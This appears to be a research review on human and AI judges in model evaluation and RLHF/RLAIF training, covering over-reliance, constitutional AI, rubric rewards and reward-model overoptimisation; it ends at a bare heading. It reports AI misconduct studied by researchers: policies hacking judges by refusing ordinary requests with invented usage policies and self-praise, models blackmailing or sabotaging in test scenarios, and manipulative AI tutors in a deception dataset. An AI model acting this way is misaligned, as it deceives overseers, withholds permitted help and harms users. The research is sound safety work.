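Routing helped much less in a broader test. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, assembled 1,886 questions from nine datasets, covering graduate-level science, logic puzzles, reading comprehension, factual search and detecting deceptive AI behaviour. More than 420 people answered them, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each one 20 times. The researchers left one dataset out of the routing tests because the AI was already right on 98.3% of its questions.

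On the 952 test questions that remained, the AI scored 68.9% and a majority vote of people scored 49.9%. The best of three routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, or about four questions. The researchers estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

On 8.9% of the questions, the AI was wrong and the human majority was right. A perfect routing rule would have sent exactly those questions to people and gained almost nine points. The actual rules captured very little of that gain.

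People can improve on an AI's uncertain verdicts only if they do better than the AI on those questions. In the fact-checking study they did, by about 11 points. But on the 122 test questions Xu and colleagues examined, where the AI's confidence was lowest for their dataset, individual people scored 28.4% and the AI 37.7%. The AI's confidence was mostly low on questions that were hard for people too.

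The other reason is that the AI was sometimes confidently wrong. A common way to evaluate a confidence score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 1 for a perfect score and 0.5 for a useless one. On a mixed sample of 191 questions, this chance was 0.81 for the best measure of GPT-5-mini's confidence. On the three deception datasets, it was about 0.5 for every measure tried. Recalibration can't fix that, because the scores don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

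People and the AI made the most different mistakes on deception. In one dataset, an AI tutor secretly tries to make a user do something unsafe. People noticed social manipulation that GPT-5-mini missed, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini noticed technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links presented as educational resources. Assigning cases by type of threat might work better than assigning them by confidence, but the researchers found this pattern by reading a small number of cases afterwards and have not tested such a rule on new ones.

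Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance on the low-confidence questions. One showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the AI had got wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

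The researchers call this over-reliance. The averages don't show over-reliance in the stricter sense, where people reject their own correct judgement, because accuracy did not fall on questions the AI got wrong. They show that the advice mostly moved people towards answers the AI could have supplied without them. But the stricter kind did occur on 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions in the wider sample, where the unassisted majority was right and both suggestions and the assisted majority were wrong.

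The other method split each question into smaller tasks and asked people only about those where the AI's confidence was below 0.8. This helped with factual questions that require several look-ups, but it failed on all 17 deception cases. In one, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the case into ten tasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. None of them was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a person doing those tasks couldn't correct the error.

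The study has several limits as a test of human judges. The participants were lay people, and some of the questions were written for experts. They could also use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, which could have made their errors more like GPT-5-mini's. The results apply to only one small model. A stronger model might leave fewer errors for people to catch, or errors of a different kind.

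### Looking for evidence after seeing the answer

In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult multiple-choice questions better than the model alone or people without it. Bowman and colleagues thought participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and proposed a simpler explanation for the questions that tested factual knowledge. Participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

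The main evidence for this explanation is that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, a pattern that also appeared in a replication. This evidence is inconclusive because people may have longer conversations about harder questions. It also doesn't explain why the teams did better on the reading comprehension questions in the same study. But if this explanation is right, participants were doing their own confidence-based routing, and their advantage came from knowing things the model didn't, so it shrinks as models learn more.

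Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which participants had little relevant knowledge. The questions were about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, and each had two possible answers. In both experiments, the AI's initial answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. Talking to it raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its initial answer every time. Half of them first read an AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers. This made no significant difference overall, although a comparison the researchers had not planned found that these participants were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong.

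Some participants did catch errors by questioning the model, GPT-3.5. In 72 cases, a participant was right where the model's initial answer had been wrong. The researchers judged that in 40 of these the participant had drawn out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several replies. In another 20, the model had given the correct answer during the conversation. A more consistent model would contradict itself less, so its errors would be harder to catch by looking for contradictions.

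The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Participants first saw GPT-4's answer and its argument. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to research, meant to help them check the argument. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Legal, medical and language experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to be useful, so the experiment tested fairly poor advice.

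More importantly, participants who saw GPT-4's answer and then researched it became more confident in the answer even when it was wrong. Offering a second wave of participants a $15 bonus per correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who finds support for one of the AI's claims may become more confident in its conclusion, even if the error lies elsewhere.

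Misleading search results could produce some of the same effect without any bias. People who researched the same questions without seeing an answer first would be a useful comparison, but the researchers had only ten. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answer, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held anyone back, but their scores suggest that the choice of human judge matters a great deal.

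Together with the fact-checking study, these results suggest that it matters whether people see the AI's verdict before forming their own view. Jain and colleagues' raters received quotations without a verdict and had to form their own view, whereas Recchia and colleagues' participants received a conclusion and then looked for evidence. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but asking a person to verify a verdict is evidently not the same as getting an independent judgement.

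### Advice from an assistant that is usually right

A study of court work found a clearer benefit from showing people the AI's verdict. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can issue a default judgment in favour of the other side. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 such requests a year in debt-collection cases, and its attorneys have about four minutes to review each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant for this task and tested it with 66 law students (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026).

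Each student had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The case files averaged about 55 pages. Students decided whether each case met seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued within four years of the last payment. The researchers randomly assigned some students to use the assistant, which gave a verdict on each requirement, with a short explanation and links to quotations or tables in the case files.

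Students with the assistant were right on about 94% of the requirements and worked 26% faster than students without it, who were right on about 88%. Students sometimes relied on the assistant too much, but they caught most of its mistakes, and the gains from its good advice outweighed the losses from its bad advice.

This seems to contradict the fact-checking study, where the AI's verdict and reasoning raised people's accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. Much of the difference comes from how often the AI was right. The court assistant was right about 93% of the time, while the fact-checker was right on only about 60% of the sentences sent to people. If the fact-checking study's effects held for an assistant that is right 93% of the time, people would gain more than 12 points overall. A net benefit from advice therefore doesn't show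 that people are good at resisting bad advice.

The assistant's high accuracy also makes it harder for people to improve on its verdicts. It scored about 93% on its own, and the students who used it scored only about one point higher. They did better than the assistant on six of the seven requirements and worse on one, but their overall advantage was not statistically significant. So although the study gives good evidence that the assistant improved the students' decisions, it gives only weak evidence that the students added anything to its verdicts.

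The advice was unusually easy to check. A student who doubted a date or an amount could click on the citation and see the passage highlighted in the original document. The assistant helped most with requirements that involve searching many pages for one fact. For example, students using it made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. Checking such a fact is much quicker than finding it, which may explain how students became both faster and more accurate. The study had no group that saw the citations without the verdicts, so it can't show which of the two helped.

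Most of the improvement came from students no longer objecting to valid cases. With the assistant, they found nine of the 11 cases with a defect serious enough to prevent a judgment, compared with eight without it. Error detection clearly improved only for requests that didn't match the original complaint, where students found 17 of 18 with the assistant, up from 11. These figures are uncertain because there were so few defective cases.

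The students were also new to the task and used the assistant in only one session. In the fact-checking study, the benefit of advice disappeared once raters had practice, and the same could happen with experienced court staff. But staff with four minutes per case might also benefit more than students with ten. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

### Do value judgements still need a person?

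All these experiments measure how often people are right. Jain and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary even if AI judges become more accurate on average. One of their reasons is that an AI judge might deliberately sabotage the process. Their most distinctive reason is that some questions, such as whether a reply is tactful or how much risk is acceptable, depend on what people want. They write that humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI on such questions. They add that people's values change, and that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation unless someone asks them.

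The argument is persuasive about where the standard comes from, but less so about who should apply it. A rater is one hired person, and an AI that has learned from many people's choices might better predict what most of them want. If the aim is instead to respect a particular user's wishes, the rater may have no special insight into those either.

Ratings also reflect what people believe to be true, as well as what they value. Someone who believes that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa will prefer the chatbot that agrees, even though they want a correct answer. That preference rests on a mistake that an AI could correct. So although people are the authority on what they value, they aren't always the best judges of which answer serves those values.

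In the experiments, people's judgements moved towards the AI's when they saw its conclusions. This is a reason for caution about having the AI supply the facts and leaving the weighing to a person. In fact-checking, researchers could detect the shift because they knew the right answers. Questions of values often have no independent answer to compare with, so a rater might adopt the AI's preference without anyone noticing. The rater's label would then add little to the AI's verdict, even though it would look like human input.

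None of the four studies tests the argument directly. The closest evidence is in Xu and colleagues' analysis of the questions where AI suggestions led people astray. Some were matters of taste, such as interpreting the humour in a cartoon caption or judging which films are similar. The majority matched the reference answer without the AI's suggestions but not with them. This fits the idea that people know something about human taste that the AI doesn't, but easily set that knowledge aside when they see its suggestions. However, the evidence comes from only a handful of questions, which the researchers interpreted after seeing the results.

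A proper test would collect the considered views of a broad group of people on new situations, then compare how closely individual raters, an AI judge and raters with AI advice match those views. If the AI matched them best, having a rater decide every case would add little, but people would still have to supply the views used to check the AI. Jain and colleagues accept that the human role may shift towards writing the rules for AI judges and evaluating their verdicts. Where raters do decide questions of value, it would be sensible to record their own answers before showing them the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking for an initial decision reduced over-reliance, and the recorded answers would also show how far the advice moved the raters.

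## How does an AI critic's verdict become a reward?

Reinforcement learning requires a number for every answer, but a critic naturally produces words or a choice. To get a number, developers can fit a reward model to the critic's choices between pairs of answers, ask the critic for a score, or have it check each answer against a list of criteria and add up the results. With any of these methods, people still decide what the critic should look for. In constitutional AI, the method that introduced critic-based rewards for chatbots, people also supplied more than 40% of the labels.

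### Constitutional AI: critique and revision

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to train a chatbot that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, without asking people to label harmful answers. Their previous chatbot, trained on human labels, often replied to sensitive questions with something like "I can't answer that", because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers.

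They started with a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it went along with most requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People had written about a quarter of these, and a language model had written the rest. The first stage has five steps:

1. The model answers the prompt. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app.
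2. A fixed instruction asks the model to identify anything harmful in its answer. It wrote that hacking into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the answer. The new version advised against the plan and warned of legal trouble.
4. The model repeats the critique and revision, for four rounds in all. Each round uses a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.
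5. The researchers train a fresh model to imitate the revised answers, along with answers to ordinary requests so that it stays helpful.

This stage involves no reward. The critique only helps to produce better examples, and it doesn't have to be very good. In one case, the user asked how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision already refused and suggested food banks. The second critique called that answer perfect, and the fourth objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the question didn't involve children. Bai and colleagues found that critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that large models revised about as well without them. They kept the critiques because reading them might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

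### Constitutional AI: from a choice to a reward

In the second stage, the critic's verdict does affect the reward. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model, the feedback model, then reads the conversation, the two answers and one of 16 principles for choosing between them. One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

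In the basic version, researchers read the feedback model's verdict from the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as the next word, which they rescale to add up to one. If "A" is twice as likely as "B", the label is 0.67 in favour of A. They then fit a reward model to these labels and, as in ordinary RLHF, train the policy against it, without using the feedback model again.

Training on the feedback model's probabilities gave much better results than rounding each one to 0 or 1. Letting the model reason in writing before it chose made its choices more accurate but pushed most of its probabilities close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme answers. Limiting every probability to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked better.

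This limit has a large effect because of how the Bradley–Terry formula converts labels into score gaps. A label of 0.98 trains the reward model to score the better answer about 3.9 points above the other, while a label of 0.6 trains it toward a gap of only 0.4. The better answer still scores higher, but the policy gains much less reward by moving far toward such answers, so the penalty for drifting from its starting point has more influence.

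### People still judged helpfulness

The original method mixed human and AI feedback. Bai and colleagues used AI labels only for harmlessness, and they fitted one reward model to the 182,831 AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The initial helpful model had also been trained with human feedback, and the researchers wrote the principles themselves, in what they describe as a fairly ad hoc way.

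Crowdworkers who compared the finished chatbots found that those trained with AI feedback were less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained entirely on human labels. This wasn't a fair test of the two kinds of label, because the human harmlessness labels were out of date. They came from the earlier project, when crowdworkers were rewarding evasion, but by the time of the evaluation the researchers were telling crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. The researchers could update the AI labels by revising the principles and generating new ones. That is a practical advantage of AI feedback, but it is little evidence of which judge is better.

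Training for too long also made the policy respond too harshly to harmful prompts, or add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. When one user asked whether white people are superior to other races, the chatbot firmly rejected the idea, then told the user that they were valued exactly as they were and that it was there to listen. Bai and colleagues call this effect Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

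They responded by rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated answers. Drawing a different principle for each label and using less confident labels also helped. They judged several of these improvements by reading examples, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### How do AI labels compare with human ones?

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google compared human and AI feedback more directly. They trained one reward model on human preferences and another on preferences from PaLM 2 L, a large language model, then used each to train a copy of the same small policy. They tested the policies on helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts.

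Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers showed PaLM 2 each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. Human evaluators then compared the trained policies with each other and with the starting model (the policy before reinforcement learning). The table shows how often the evaluators preferred the first policy named.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
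|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |
| Direct AI scores against the starting model | 74% | 66% |

On both tasks, the policies trained on AI labels were about as good as those trained on human labels. For harmless dialogue, evaluators judged each reply separately and rated 88% harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before either kind of training. Combining human and AI labels did no better than human labels alone, though the researchers think other ways of combining them might.

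The AI achieved this even though its labels often differed from the human ones. With the best prompt for each task, it agreed with the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues note that people agreed with each other on 73 to 77% of summary pairs. But they measured the AI only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident. Those pairs are probably easier, so the AI may not have matched human agreement on ordinary pairs.

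The harmlessness result shows that agreement with human labels is an incomplete measure of an AI judge. The AI disagreed with people on more than a quarter of these pairs, yet its labels produced the more harmless policy. Some of these disagreements may have been human mistakes, and others may have been AI mistakes too scattered for the reward model to learn from.

### Asking the critic for a score

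Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model, so that it couldn't go stale as the policy changed. In their direct version, the AI judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10. The researchers use the probability of each possible rating to calculate an average:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge gives a 50% chance to a rating of 8, 30% to 7 and 20% to 9, the score is the weighted average, 7.9. Averaging distinguishes answers that would both get an 8 if the judge had to choose one number. The researchers then rescale the score to run from −1 to 1 and use it as the reward.

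The last row of the table gives the results. For a fairer comparison on summaries, Lee and colleagues trained a policy through a reward model, using the same small judge that scored the other policy directly. Evaluators preferred the directly scored policy 60% of the time. The researchers suggest this is because the reward model loses some of the judge's information and becomes stale.

The drawback of direct scoring is that the judge has to process every answer during reinforcement learning. A judge that only labels a fixed set of pairs can be much larger, because it labels them only once. Size affects accuracy. PaLM 2 L's judgments matched people's on 78% of summary pairs, while the smallest version's matched on only 63%.

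### Was the critic just a better teacher?

A strong model can improve a weaker one as a critic, by judging its answers, or as a teacher, by writing answers for it to imitate. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that popular open-source methods used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic. They suspected that much of the benefit credited to feedback came simply from using the stronger model.

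They tested this on several open models, with the same prompts for each method. Adding GPT-4's feedback to training on GPT-3.5's answers improved nearly all the models substantially, often by more than ten percentage points. But models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the feedback, the feedback added very little. The pattern was the same with Claude as the stronger model. They also used the critic to evaluate the final models, which should have favoured the models trained on its feedback.

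A simplified example shows how imitating a teacher can work better than feedback on the student's own answers. The researchers imagined 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers were mostly around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Even when every comparison was correct, feedback only moved the student towards the better of its own answers, because it hardly ever produced one as good as the teacher's for the critic to reward. Imitating the teacher gave a higher average quality.

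This is a serious objection to treating improvement over a weak starting model as evidence for AI feedback. It applies to part of Lee and colleagues' work, because PaLM 2 L was much larger than the policy and they didn't test a policy that imitated PaLM 2 L's answers. It doesn't affect their comparison of human and AI labels, since both policies began from the same model.

Imitation of a stronger model also can't explain the result on helpful dialogue with direct scores, because the judge had the same weights as the policy at the start of training. Human evaluators still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. A model can therefore recognise better answers than it typically gives, and feedback can make it give them more often. This matters most to a developer training its most capable model, which has no stronger model to imitate.

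Sharma and colleagues similarly limit their claim. They studied how well models follow instructions, and they expect AI feedback to be useful when the student's answers are varied enough and the critic's labels are good. They also say developers could use it cheaply to make models safer. They warn against applying their result to human feedback, because people often prefer answers that are better than the ones they would take the time to write.

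### Scoring answers against a rubric

Asking for a score from 1 to 10 leaves the AI judge to decide what makes an answer good. A rubric specifies this for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write between 7 and 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, based on a reference answer. They labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. In one version of the method, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

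total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Suppose a medical question has one criterion of each kind: naming the right condition, explaining the evidence, using plain language and avoiding a dangerous drug. An answer that meets all of them except explaining the evidence scores 2.2 ÷ 2.9, or 0.76. An answer that names the wrong condition but meets the other three still scores 0.66. A weighted sum lets an answer offset failure on an essential criterion by meeting others, which may be one reason the researchers found fixed weights brittle. They got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score.

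The table shows their results on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policies trained on a separate set of HealthBench conversations.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| AI score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
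| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly did better than a plain score, but showing the judge a reference answer achieved most of that improvement. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed scoring with a reference, but the difference is only 0.3 points. The best result came from using both a rubric and a reference answer, which suggests that judges benefit from information about the right answer as well as a checklist. Imitation did worst here, so Sharma and colleagues' result doesn't hold for every kind of example answer.

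The same small model, GPT-4o mini, judged answers during training and in the main evaluation, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge. Another test avoids most of this problem because it uses multiple-choice science questions with fixed answers. On that test, the best rubric method beat plain scoring by up to 7% (relative), compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

Developers can also give faults a negative weight, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, so that an answer earns credit for avoiding them. Policies can learn to exploit the judge's errors on these criteria too. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists several recent projects that use rubrics to train models on tasks where no program can check the answer, and others that generate the rubrics automatically.

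The method is cheap on a small scale. In *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a model on about 320 prompts, each with around seven criteria selected by experts, and the AI judging cost about $12. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then declined. A different AI judge also compared the model before and after training, but the researchers considered the result inconclusive.

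### From principles to explanations

Anthropic's current constitution is very different from the 16 principles of 2022. In January, the company replaced a list of standalone principles with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a longer explanation of how its model, Claude, should behave and why. Anthropic keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases, but argues a model that understands the reasons will cope better with situations no rule anticipated. The constitution covers the general-access models and doesn't fully fit some specialised ones.

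Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training. Claude uses it to write training documents, conversations and model answers, and to rank possible responses. The ranking resembles what the 2022 feedback model did, and the written answers resemble the revisions from the first stage.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of constitutional training carry over to new situations. Its main tests were fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goal. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did one of these things 22% of the time.

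The researchers first trained Claude on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI had behaved well, using an AI judge to remove bad examples. This reduced the rate only to 15%. Filtering the examples with the reward model from Claude's RLHF training worked even worse. The researchers think this reward model, like Claude, had a poor sense of how an AI should behave in such situations. If they are right, the reward model was of little use as a critic because it shared Claude's blind spot.

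Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. But the researchers worried that training on examples so similar to the test would hide the problem without solving it, so they wrote a different set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. This set produced the same improvement with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better on a broader automated behaviour assessment.

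Most of that improvement depended on a step much like the critique and revision of 2022. Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution, then rewrote the answer to follow that part more closely. The rate of bad behaviour was about 1% with this step and 19% without it.

Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. In one experiment, they reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although most of the stories were unrelated to blackmail. The benefit remained after reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

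These results are encouraging for constitutions, but in most of the experiments the model imitated text that an AI had written or revised, rather than receiving an AI's verdict as its reward. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but they give no figures. They don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking, and they say developers still need a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

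### What is public about current models

Anthropic has confirmed that AI-generated rankings can be used in Claude's training, but has not said how much they matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes the later stages of training only as aiming for behaviour in line with the constitution. It also says the company hires people to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions synthetic text and "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could cover human choices, AI choices or both. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed little about how it built that model.

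Both people and AI therefore help train Claude, as they did in 2022. The descriptions don't specify what share of the preferences comes from each, which model acts as the judge, or whether its verdicts reward the policy directly or are used to train a reward model. Without these details, outsiders can't tell how closely published experiments resemble the training of Anthropic's current models.

### Why consistent errors are more dangerous

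Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier and AI labels more biased. This difference matters a great deal once a policy trains on the labels, so the choice between them isn't only about cost, even though they gave equal results in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

Suppose answer A is better than answer B, but human labellers pick B by mistake 25% of the time. With enough labels, the reward model learns that labellers pick A 75% of the time and scores A about 1.1 points higher. The gap is smaller than it should be, but training still favours the better answer. Halving the random error in the estimate takes about four times as many labels.

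Suppose an AI judge is right on 95% of pairs, and all of its errors have the same cause. It prefers any answer that ends with an unnecessary reassurance, and 5% of the pairs contain one such answer. The judge looks much more accurate than the people, but collecting more of its labels only repeats the mistake. Reinforcement learning then makes these reassurances more common, because they score well, until almost every answer includes one. The 95% accuracy applied to the answers the policy gave before training, and the policy now mostly gives the kind of answer the judge gets wrong.

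The stock reassurances that Bai and colleagues observed fit this pattern, though they didn't trace the reassurances to a particular error in the labels. An error does this kind of damage only if it changes how answers to the same prompt compare. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a judge that gives every answer two extra points does no harm, because the training algorithm rewards each answer relative to 15 others for the same prompt. But if the judge gave those points only to confident answers, the policy would learn to sound confident.

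People make consistent errors too. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers often enough for the chatbot to learn to give them. But human disagreement isn't always error. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) argues that disagreement can count as noise when labellers stand in for the designers, but is part of the answer when they are there to show what a community finds offensive. An AI judge's probability of 0.6 can't simply replace that information, because it expresses how sure the judge is, which may not match the share of people who agree.

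Once developers identify a consistent error, they can often correct it easily, as Lee and colleagues did by showing each pair in both orders. Unknown errors are harder to correct. Using 16 principles makes the labels less dependent on the wording of any one of them, but the same feedback model still interprets them all. Asking the same judge repeatedly may not help either. When Lee and colleagues sampled several lines of reasoning from their AI judge and averaged its verdicts, agreement with people fell.

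Lee and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may amplify any biases the AI judge passes on. For high-stakes uses such as medicine, law and employment, they recommend treating the judgements of carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

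## What happens when a policy is trained against an AI critic?

Reinforcement learning amplifies an AI judge's errors, sometimes until a high reward is almost no evidence of a good answer. To detect this, researchers need a measure of quality that they keep out of training. On tasks with known answers, they can count how many the policy gets right. On other tasks, they often use a stronger or more trusted evaluator, called a gold judge. If the reward rises while the gold judge's scores fall, the policy is exploiting the critic.

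### The rise and fall of true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect systematically. The OpenAI researchers couldn't afford enough human labels, so they treated the scores of one large reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

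They used two kinds of optimisation. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Two simple curves fitted the results:

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

R is the gain in true reward, as measured by the gold model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the initial policy. The constant α describes how much true reward the policy gains as it first moves away from its starting point, and β describes how quickly exploitation reduces that gain. Both constants depend on the reward model.

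True reward rises and then declines, while the score from the small reward model keeps climbing. Under reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The formula implies that the whole gain is gone if training carries the policy about 2.7 times that far.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then found that it held for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard.

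Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues didn't find an explicit law for the amount of data. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

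In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty used in RLHF to keep a policy close to its starting point had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting point, a policy trained with the penalty earned no more true reward than one trained without it. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) warns that its curves might fail for policies that can actively manipulate the scorer, which the models it tested were too weak to do.

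### Judges that look equally good on a test

Developers usually choose an AI judge by how well it agrees with trusted labels on a fixed set of answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that this agreement poorly predicts how well the judge works as a reward signal.

Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. Most of the judges that reasoned had learned by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. The researchers then trained policies against the judges for up to 1,200 steps, where a step is one round of answering, scoring and updating.

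The table shows how well five of the judges agreed with the gold judge and how the policies trained against those judges performed. An agreement score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold judge's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
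| 4B, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |

Policies hacked some of the judges, including the one with the highest agreement. They took longer to hack larger non-reasoning judges, but neither size nor a penalty for drifting prevented the hacking.

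The policies trained with the imitating judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, and then their gold scores rose sharply. Liu and colleagues read the answers of one policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests. It justified each refusal with an invented usage policy and added a favourable assessment of its own answer. It did this consistently in the roughly 100 examples they inspected. The gold judge still scored these answers highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to counter this strategy.

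The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. On creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which put this small model above Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2% on those prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. This second policy had learned to add requirements to the user's request that its own answer met.

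Liu and colleagues suggest that learning from the gold judge's reasoning gives the smaller judge more detailed supervision. The smaller judge may also have copied the gold judge's blind spots. In that case, a policy that learned to fool the smaller judge would fool the gold judge too, and the rising gold scores would reflect a shared weakness rather than a better reward. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a gold judge also needs checking. The researchers found the problem by reading the answers.

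### More convincing wrong answers

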